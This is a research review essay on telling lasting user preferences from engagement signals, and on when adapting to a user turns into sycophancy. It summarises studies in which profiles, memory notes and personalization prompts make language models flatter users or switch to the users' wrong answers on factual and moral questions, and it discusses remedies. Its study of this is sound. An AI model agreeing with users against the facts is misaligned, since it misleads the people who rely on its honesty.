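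### The film nobody watches

Recommending what people say they value, instead of what they click on, can fail too, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe in *Recommendation and Temptation*. When Netflix still sent out DVDs, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study of a DVD rental service whose customers watched films in a different order than they had requested them.

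In Anwar and colleagues' model, every option has some enrichment, which is its value to the person, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. People pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose Ana weighs them equally:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Good drama | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 9 | 5 |

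If the site offers only the documentary, she scrolls on her phone and gets 1. If it offers the drama, she watches it and gets 6. On a long flight without her phone, she would watch the documentary if the drama weren't available. (The owner of the unwatched DVD finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.) The best recommendation therefore depends on what she will watch and what else she could be doing.

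To estimate the two quantities, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible for a two-hour film someone has just watched, but less so for a thumbs-up given seconds after reading praise. OpenAI's experience with such thumbs-up ratings is a reason to doubt the assumption there.

Clicks are useful evidence of what people want, so it goes too far to call the continued reliance on revealed preferences "indefensible", as Anwar and colleagues note some scholars do. When Ana says she wants documentaries, she may be describing the person she would like to be, and she might calmly endorse an evening of gossip videos after a hard day. Her clicks and her answers are a check on each other, because she may state ambitions she never acts on and follow impulses she regrets.

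There is also evidence that learning from behaviour benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which consumers gained substantially more from personalized rankings than from a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. The gains were measured as consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to buyers exceeds its price. But economists usually infer that value from purchases, so such a result can't show whether buyers were later glad of what they bought.

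### One reaction to interpret the others

Another fix starts from a single reaction whose meaning seems clear, which Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) call an anchor in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They used the "See less often" button on Twitter's notifications, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and applied the method to three days of data from millions of users.

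Suppose, with invented numbers, that people press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they have clicked, they didn't value a quarter of those, so a click indicates value 75% of the time. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they have replied to, a reply indicates value 95% of the time.

The calculation goes wrong if some worthless notifications attract more presses than others. People often click on a notification to find out what it is about before pressing the button. If clicking raises the press rate on worthless notifications from 4% to 8%, the same 1% press rate means that only an eighth of the clicked notifications lacked value. A version of the model that ignored this effect estimated a 32% chance that a clicked notification had value, below the 50% that the researchers had assumed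 for notifications in general. With the effect included, the estimate was 65% for a click, 84% for following a link in the tweet and 93% for a reply.

Temptation can cause the opposite error. If people pressed the button on only 0.4% of the posts that hooked them and that they later regretted, the model would conclude that 10% of these posts lack value, when all of them do. The model gave a 95% chance of value to any tweet on which someone lingered for more than 12 seconds, but a tweet that provokes people can hold them that long too.

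Milli, Belli and Hardt judged their model by whether it ordered the reactions sensibly, and left comparison with users' own answers for later. The exact percentages also depend on a rough assumption that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone. An approving reaction would not necessarily make a better anchor because, as they point out, people marked tweets as favourites to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

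### Counting return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, ignore what people click on during a visit and look at when they come back. They assume that a moreish visit draws people back soon or not at all, while a useful one keeps drawing them back for longer. In their model, each past visit adds to the rate at which a user returns:

added return rate = m·k₁·exp(−k₁s) + u·k₂·exp(−k₂s)

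Here s is the time since that visit, m is how moreish the visit was, u is how useful it was, and k₁ and k₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. In most of their simulations, k₁ is 4 and k₂ is 1. If a visit was equally moreish and useful, impulse at first adds four times as much to the return rate as usefulness does. One unit of time later, it adds a fifth as much.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a user's tastes for moreish and for useful content can both be identified from such data if three conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different speeds, the content must vary enough, and what the site shows must not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. A recommender that adapts after every visit would break the last condition.

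The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used more than a million visits by a single artificial user. The model itself generated all the visits, so the simulations could not test whether real people behave as the model assumes. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could no longer tell them apart.

Habit causes this problem. Someone may open the same app every morning for years without getting much from it, but the model would attribute those visits to usefulness. Harsanyi's addict, who wants to quit, would look like a satisfied customer. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. They argue that return visits should still be a better guide than clicks on the whole, since other studies have found that people tend to stay with services that are useful to them. That may be true on average but wrong for a particular user. They also warn against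 simply maximizing daily visitors, because a company could do that with moreish content.

### Two experiments with live feeds

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky that found a difference engagement data had not shown. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and toxic posts. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

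After the election, users with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users with the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. A company that watched only those actions would not have seen that people liked one feed better. The result may not hold elsewhere, because Bluesky's users lean left and the weeks around an election are unusual.

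Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment in 2023 with 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter). Users who switched from the chronological feed to X's algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 SD, but their wellbeing did not change significantly. This is consistent with the extra engagement bringing little benefit, though seven weeks with a different feed may be too small a change to affect life satisfaction. The algorithm also led some users to follow political activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Following an account is therefore a less independent sign of what someone wants than it seems. This matters for the Twitter audit because its chronological feed consisted of followed accounts.

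### From feeds to assistants

A long conversation with an assistant is as ambiguous as a long visit to a video site. Ana may send twenty messages about her story because each reply improves it, or because the assistant mentions one fault at a time instead of listing them all at once. A tempting reply can likewise displace a more useful one. If the assistant offers her a flattering critique and a frank one, she may choose the flattering one, even though she would have read and used the frank one if it were the only one offered.

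The repairs carry over less well to assistants. A "See less often" button would rarely catch flattery, since few people complain about a compliment while they are enjoying it. Return visits are hard to interpret when someone has to use an assistant for her job, and a new user hasn't made any yet.

Assistants have some advantages over feeds, though. A recommender has to choose among items that already exist, and the most useful one may be dull. An assistant writes a new reply each time, so it can list every fault gently, unless its training has tied warmth to agreement. Ana also tells it what she is after. Asking why her ending fails is better evidence of her purpose than clicking on a video about endings. But a request can be aspirational too. She may ask for brutal honesty, get it, and then not work on the story for four months.

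## When adapting to a user becomes sycophancy

An assistant can tactfully tell Ana that her ending fails, but it would be sycophantic to tell her that it works. Many cases are harder to classify, because advice, explanations and judgments of quality can rightly differ between people.

### The variation test

One way to draw the line is to compare the answers that two users would get to the same request. This test has three premises:

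1. Some facts about a user change which answer is right. A safe dose of a medicine can depend on her weight, and a good restaurant depends on what she eats.
2. A user's opinion about a matter doesn't change the facts of that matter. Sydney is no more the capital of Australia for someone who is sure that it is.
3. Answers to two users should differ only where the difference between the users changes what the right answer is.

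Two users who differ only in their opinions should get the same facts. Tone, examples and recommendations on matters of taste can still vary, because people differ in what they find clear and what they enjoy. One can test for this by keeping the request the same, changing one thing about the user, and seeing which parts of the answer change.

A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right about such questions 80% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule divides the assistant's odds of 19 to 1 by 4, which leaves it 83% sure. It should keep its answer but express a little less confidence. If the user did no better than chance, her opinion shouldn't change the assistant's confidence. The assistant also shouldn't count the same opinion again each time it appears in her profile.

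An assistant that tells everyone their work is brilliant would pass the test, because its answers don't vary from user to user. The test therefore detects only the sycophancy that comes from adapting to a user. Detecting sycophancy of other kinds requires knowing the right answer.

### Hard cases

Suppose two people ask whether to leave a steady job and write novels full time. One has three years' savings, and the other has a mortgage and two children. The assistant can reasonably give them different advice, based on their circumstances and how much each minds risk. But it should give both the same estimate of how many first novels earn their authors a living, even if one of them hopes for a higher number.

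A Jewish user and a Muslim user who ask whether they may eat shrimp are probably asking different questions, since each wants to know what their own tradition permits. Jewish dietary law forbids shrimp and most schools of Islamic law allow it, so the answers should differ. If both ask how old the Earth is, the assistant should give them the same figure, though it could add how thinkers in each tradition have reconciled it with scripture. The question of whether God exists is harder because people disagree about how to settle it, but the test still rules out telling believers that God exists and atheists that God doesn't.

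How good Ana's story is depends partly on its purpose. A loose plot may not matter in a bedtime story for her niece, but it would be a flaw in a submission to a literary magazine. The assistant's assessment can therefore depend on her aim, but not on the fact that she wrote the story. If she asks whether it is ready for the magazine, she should get the same answer as a stranger who asks the same question about the same text. If she asks only what works in it, the assistant can leave out the faults.

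Political explanations raise the most serious objection to the test. Suppose two users ask for a hundred words on carbon taxes. One reads mainly that such a tax gives companies a reason to cut emissions, and the other reads mainly that it raises fuel prices for rural households. Every sentence in both is true, but the emphasis differs. Facts should be the same for everyone, but emphasis isn't a fact, and it isn't just a matter of taste either. A short explanation has to leave things out, and the test seems to give no guidance on which things.

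We can answer part of this objection by comparing what each reader would believe afterwards. If one reader concludes that the tax reduces emissions and the other concludes that it doesn't, the emphasis has changed the factual content, and the test applies. In some other cases, the user's purpose determines what to emphasize. A farmer deciding whether to replace a tractor needs to know about fuel prices, whatever his politics. But two accounts can leave their readers with equally accurate beliefs while making different considerations seem important, and the test doesn't determine which account is better. An assistant could at least say which angle it has taken. Saying so would matter more for someone who got every explanation from the same angle, because over time she would learn much more about one side's concerns than the other's.

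### Flattering the person and mirroring the viewpoint

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al.) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. A model shows agreement sycophancy when it excessively mirrors a user's positive self-image, through flattery or undue agreement, and perspective sycophancy when it excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. Assuring Ana that she was right to snap at a friend who criticized her story would be agreement sycophancy. Explaining a carbon tax to her only through her political party's concerns would be perspective sycophancy, even if the model never endorsed the party.

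The researchers studied both kinds with real users. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini as they would normally use an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without information about each student. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

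| Model | Sycophantic replies with no user information | Change with the student's conversations (points) | Change with a profile drawn from them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

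In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Their other results support this. In the two models for which they measured it, how accurately the model had guessed a student's personality made no significant difference. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The figures for Llama are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude many long conversations in which it produced nonsense.

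To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student read an explanation written with access to their conversations and one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their political views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

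This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than the results on personal dilemmas. A model asked for any one tax policy can pick one a conservative would like and still describe it accurately. Whether it should is again the problem of emphasis, and the researchers accept that calling such mirroring excessive requires a normative judgment.

### When the profile fits the claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, whose grader separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement, also tested profiles, on more models and with better controls. They invented 953 people, each with a description and a long conversation history. They then wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of these people about something it should have questioned. Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile.

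Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase was about 7 points for both high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

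The profile had a weaker effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. Together, the profile and the conversation raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.42 points, and the technical conversation alone lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversations without a profile raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from someone else, so personal context may encourage some agreement whoever the user is.

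Without any added context, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for messages in which the user showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Part of this gap could come from other differences between the messages. When a user seems reluctant to hear a correction, an assistant should word it carefully but still give it.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a profile must fit the request to have much effect. In the Meta experiment, only a matching profile had much effect. In the study of students, profiles increased agreement by up to 45 points, even though the dilemmas were about strangers' quarrels, which no student's profile was written to fit. The instruction to personalize may explain the difference. Varying the instruction and the profile separately could show how much each contributes.

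### Notes that leave out the correction

Many assistants don't put whole conversations into the model's input. Instead, a memory system extracts short notes from past conversations, stores them, and later supplies the ones that seem relevant. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial systems of this kind, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral rule that could justify acting wrongly. Models then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the wrong answer the user's view suggested. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

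| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of the moral questions when given the whole conversation and on 40.2% when given Mem0's notes. The notes contained far less of the user's opinion than the conversation did, but they often left out the assistant's objections to it. Mem0 kept an average of 47 tokens, or word pieces, from each moral conversation. When the simulated assistant had criticized the user's view instead of supporting it, the later switching rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user then accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, presumably because Mem0 recorded the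 change of mind.

The prompt that accompanied the information also affected how often models switched. Models switched on 21.4% of the moral questions when they received the whole conversation with the prompt normally used for memories, but on only 12.6% when they received the same conversation with a minimal prompt.

Notes can also correct a model. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, Mem0's notes led it to the right moral answer 87% of the time. On moral questions, models seem to follow stored opinions readily, whether or not the opinions are correct. A model that does this isn't treating the opinion as evidence, which the variation test allows, because it isn't estimating how reliable the user is.

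The moral results may partly reflect how models interpreted the questions. A model given a note about the user's principles might answer by those principles instead of its own judgment. But the questions came from a collection of stories with strong agreement about which action was right, so most people would still count such answers as mistakes.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a different design. Its 1,700 questions draw on the long conversation histories of 20 people. Some contain a false claim related to the person's interests, some invite the model to take the person's side in a moral or social dilemma, and others refer to things the person never said. Scores run from 0 for complete sycophancy to 100 for complete resistance. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on false claims and 83 on dilemmas. With each of four memory methods, it scored 38 to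 44 on false claims and 43 to 51 on dilemmas.

One of these methods retrieved relevant material from past conversations, but it did no better on false claims than the systems that wrote notes. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, however, access to the whole conversation nearly eliminated the problem. The two results are compatible, because a whole conversation includes any correction the assistant made at the time. Hu and colleagues put the false claims in the new questions, so there was no reason to expect the retrieved material to contain corrections of them. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Stored memories received more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question, which may be why even irrelevant memories affected the replies.

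### Profile or memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. A language model judged how far each reply moved from a general answer towards the user's preferences, with 100 meaning no movement. GPT-5.4 scored 76 with neither, 73 with memories alone and 10 with a profile alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55, 45 and 1. The profile changed both models' replies far more than the memories did, which at first seems to contradict the results on memory systems.

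Memories had little effect on GPT-5.4, perhaps because the researchers wrote them to touch on the question without containing an answer. The user's preferences were in the profile instead. In the tests of Mem0, MemOS and Zep, the memories contained the user's opinion. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the input contains an opinion on the subject, and may depend less on which component supplies it. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side.

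These scores don't show how much of the movement towards users' preferences was wrong. Such movement may be appropriate on matters of taste, although the questions were selected to be answerable without personal information. The scale also measures more than the effect of personalization, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 when it had no information about the user. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, profiles lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 points. This suggests that profiles mostly don't change models' answers on facts they have learned well, and have more influence on questions without a fixed answer.

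In a further experiment on emphasis, the researchers collected the options that models suggested in response to 100 requests for advice, and had a language model mark which would be useful to each of 50 invented people. Human reviewers agreed with about 84% of the judgments they checked. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options useful to a person when it had no profile of them, but only 34% when it had one. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. The profiles led models to leave out options that would have suited the people described, and one can object to that without knowing what a neutral emphasis would be. A narrower answer may still sometimes be better, since few people want twenty suggestions.

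### Advice and debate

Not every study finds that knowing the user makes a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented people and compared the replies with ones written without a description. For each pair, a language model judged which reply showed more emotional support and which showed more deference on the substance. A score of 50% means that it chose the reply written with a description half the time, so the description made no difference.

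| Quality of the reply | Personal advice | Moral judgment of a user at fault |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More tentative wording | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| More blame placed on the user | Not measured | 50.3% |

In personal advice, the replies became warmer but also more often questioned how the user saw the problem. In moral judgments, they became warmer without assigning blame differently. In debates on public issues, the personalized reply was the more open to the user's position 70.4% of the time. Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role, since an adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, whereas a debate partner may use them to avoid conflict.

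This explanation fits only some of the results. The researchers also class moral judgment as advice, but personalization didn't make the models more independent on moral judgments. Their measure of openness in debates also counts hedges, questions and a lack of confidence, so a reply can score as more open without conceding anything. Because they assigned the descriptions at random, a model that challenged someone's framing by citing their personality may have been using an irrelevant trait. By the variation test, that could be as much of a mistake as agreeing too readily.

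A longer experiment, which used only Qwen3 235B, measured changes of position directly. One instance of the model defended a view for ten rounds while another challenged it. A description of the challenger didn't significantly increase how often the defender reversed its view. When the challenger built its arguments around personal experience, the odds of a reversal were about 2.4 times as high as with generic arguments. Personal experience can be good evidence, but here the model had made it up to fit the description.

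Kelley and Riedl also tested law and philosophy questions with known answers. Models deferred to users who said they strongly believed a wrong answer, but descriptions of the user didn't systematically make this worse.

Kelley and Riedl's result on moral judgment differs from that of the study of students, although both used dilemmas from the same forum. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the user in the study of students asked whether they had been wrong, while Kelley and Riedl described the situation in neutral language. The models and measures also differed. But Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description, which again suggests that the instruction to personalize is a likely cause of the large increases.

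### What invented users cannot show

Invented users let researchers change one detail and keep everything else the same, as the variation test requires. But they don't show how often sycophancy occurs in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed systems fail. They designed their messages to elicit agreement, and their profiles were complete and accurate. Real profiles contain gaps and mistakes, which might weaken the effect or lead a model to agree with opinions the user never held.

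The conversations may also be unrealistic. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their scientific conversations and 50 moral ones. Most raters found the large majority at least partly realistic. But only 38% of the scientific conversations received a rating of very realistic from at least one of their four raters, compared with 96% of a sample of real conversations.

A more basic limitation is that researchers can't learn from an invented person what would be good for her. She has no preferences beyond those in her description, so nobody can ask her a week later whether she wishes the assistant had disagreed. Researchers can check whether a model abandoned a known fact, but they have to decide in advance what Ana, who wants encouragement, ought to want. Random descriptions also remove the connection between a person and her questions. Someone who has often written about her difficult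 brother may ask about a family quarrel because of that history, and an answer that takes it into account could be more accurate.

The study used real students, but only 38 of them, and the dilemmas were not their own. A better test would use requests people had actually made and have those people judge the answers some time later.

### Remedies and their costs

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system that caused the most sycophancy overall. They also measured how well models recalled facts from long conversations, because a memory system has to retain information to be useful.

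| Change | Switching on moral questions | Recall | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% | – |
| Warn that memories may contain mistaken opinions, and ask for a neutral judgment | 26.5% | 72.6% | Slightly worse recall |
| Include the assistant's replies when extracting notes | 20.3% | 75.2% | Notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user |
| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% | No way to update old summaries |

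The summaries took up about as much space as ordinary notes, so the improvement didn't come from storing more text. They also improved recall, so a memory system can remember more about users while agreeing with fewer of their mistakes. This advantage might shrink over months of use, as old summaries pile up and contradict each other.

Hu and colleagues found less encouraging results when they filtered or compressed memories just before the model replied, without changing the stored copies. Some methods improved the overall score on their test by up to 20%, but they often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall improved the score by at most 6.7%. The score also covers irrelevant and repetitive use of memories, so it doesn't isolate the effect on sycophancy.

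A model can let a user's preference influence its answer without mentioning it. Asking the model to consider first whether it needs the personal information reduces this influence less than it reduces irrelevant mentions of personal details. When Wang and colleagues tried this with both a profile and memories in the input, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant mentions rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting the user's preferences rose only from 20 to 48, still far below the 99.5 it scored without personal information.

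A stricter remedy is to withhold the profile when the question is factual. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose this but did not test it. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested something close to it in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They first showed that even style preferences can reduce accuracy. Adding a relevant preference, such as one for concise answers, made GPT-4.1 fail on 5% of the multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly, and Mistral-7B on 26%. A request for brevity can cut short the reasoning a model needs to answer correctly.

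In their remedy, a model answers without seeing the preferences, and a second step then adapts the answer to them. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it was wrong or ignored the preference. Failures fell from 20.9% to 18.1% for Llama 3 8B, from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral 8x7B. The method requires an extra step for every reply, and most of the failures remained.

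Withholding everything about the user would also go too far, since even the answer to a factual question about a medicine may depend on an allergy recorded in the profile. The variation test suggests keeping the user's circumstances and aims in the first stage and holding back only her opinions and her liking for praise. For Ana, the assistant would draft a critique knowing that she writes for a literary magazine but not that she prefers encouragement, and would then soften the wording. It should also check that the softened version still includes every fault, since training models to write more warmly has made them less accurate. None of these studies tested dividing the profile this way, and some entries would be hard to sort. For example, "writes for pleasure" is an aim, but it also hints at how much criticism she wants.

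### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its rules for how models should behave. The rules now follow five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Honesty means that the model is truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. On this reading, a memory can help a model work out what Ana is asking for, but it doesn't justify misstating what the model thinks of her ending.

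The version this replaced, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), came close to stating the variation test. It held that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on the user's phrasing, and that a model may empathize with a user's stance but should not change its own just to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

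Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, also tells them not to be sycophantic. It accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is close to a reflective preference. It allows Claude to choose what to emphasize and to frame things compassionately, provided that this doesn't mislead. By that standard, an assistant could begin Ana's critique with what works in her story, but if she had asked whether the story was ready for the magazine, the assistant couldn't leave her believing that the ending works too.

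## Lasting preferences, passing moods and answers made up on the spot

Under reading (d), Ana usually wants bluntness and picked the warm critiques because of a bad day. That assumes she has a usual preference, but she may never have thought about how she likes her stories criticized, and may have picked a critique only because the assistant asked her to.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published evidence that many people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions roughly every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side the next time, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind would probably have made them match less well.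 Converse concluded that, on at least one question, a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes.

The same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed opinion but sometimes gave an answer that didn't match it because the question was vague. Such errors would lower agreement just as much over two years as over four. Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that vague questions could account for much of the instability. The dispute matters for Ana's assistant because asking her several times will reveal a preference that she reports unreliably, but will only produce more random answers if she has no preference.

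### Preferences that depend on the question

People may also form a preference while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic says that this happens often. He compares preferences to the pitches in a joke about a baseball umpire, who says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

His main evidence is an effect called preference reversal. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets:

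- The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

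Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. Prices and winnings are both in money, so the winnings get extra weight. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners rather than money, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Choosing between options has its own bias, because people tend to favour the option that does better on whatever seems most important. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Ana might likewise prefer the more thorough of two critiques when she compares them side by side, but give the kinder one a thumbs-up when she rates each separately. A system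 that pools both kinds of feedback would then average two different rankings.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results with an experiment designed around 13 possible objections, but they found the reversals anyway. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through experience: their first answers to an unfamiliar problem are confused, and practice with real consequences brings them closer to a consistent preference they already had. Slovic reports two experiments that fit this idea. They eliminated reversals by putting people in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, people may simply have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties, without discovering what they wanted.

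Slovic and Plott both give reasons to distrust early answers about unfamiliar things. Slovic limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it needn't apply to someone ordering her usual coffee. Few-shot inference depends on a user's first few answers, which may be her least settled. Ana's two picks are better evidence of what she prefers if she has had fifty stories criticized than if this is her first.

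### The same person asked again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

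Suppose that people have a stable preference in each comparison, and that each answer matches it with probability q, independently of the other answer. Two answers agree if both match the preference or neither does, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

The solution above one half is q = 0.8, so each answer matches the stable preference about 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 87%, and the range would be wider if we accounted for having only ten people. The estimate is also approximate because people could call the replies about the same, so some mismatches may be ties instead of reversals.

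The 80% could be too high because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If someone always favours the longer reply out of habit, her two answers will agree, and the calculation will count the habit as part of her preference. The figure also doesn't measure how well her answers match her reflective preference.

Converse's account fits the 68% equally well. If people had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and flipped a coin in the other 64%, they would agree with themselves in 36% + 32% = 68% of cases. A third round of questions wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because under both, 52% of the comparisons would get the same answer all three times. Ten rounds would, because about 11% of the comparisons would get ten identical answers if every answer were 80% reliable, and 36% would if people had firm preferences about some pairs and none about the rest.

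Recommender systems have a similar problem with ratings. In 2009, Xavier Amatriain and colleagues had people rate the same films on several occasions. On a five-star scale, a person's two ratings of a film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If both ratings are equally unreliable, each typically differs from the person's lasting opinion by 0.4 to 0.6 stars, so even perfect estimates of people's lasting opinions would miss their next ratings by that much.

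Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This isn't directly comparable to results on preferences, since a one-point change can reverse a slight preference. But people may be more consistent about whether two replies are alike than about which they prefer.

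### What kind of inconsistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the causes of inconsistent ratings in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The two exchanges were exactly the same in 44 of these, which the researchers sorted into four types:

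| Type | Share of the 44 | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 32% | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 9% | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

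The percentages cover only ratings that were already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended partly on content. Ghafouri and colleagues classed inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they assumed that a greeting gives no basis for a preference. Someone could still have a real but changeable view of how friendly an assistant should be.

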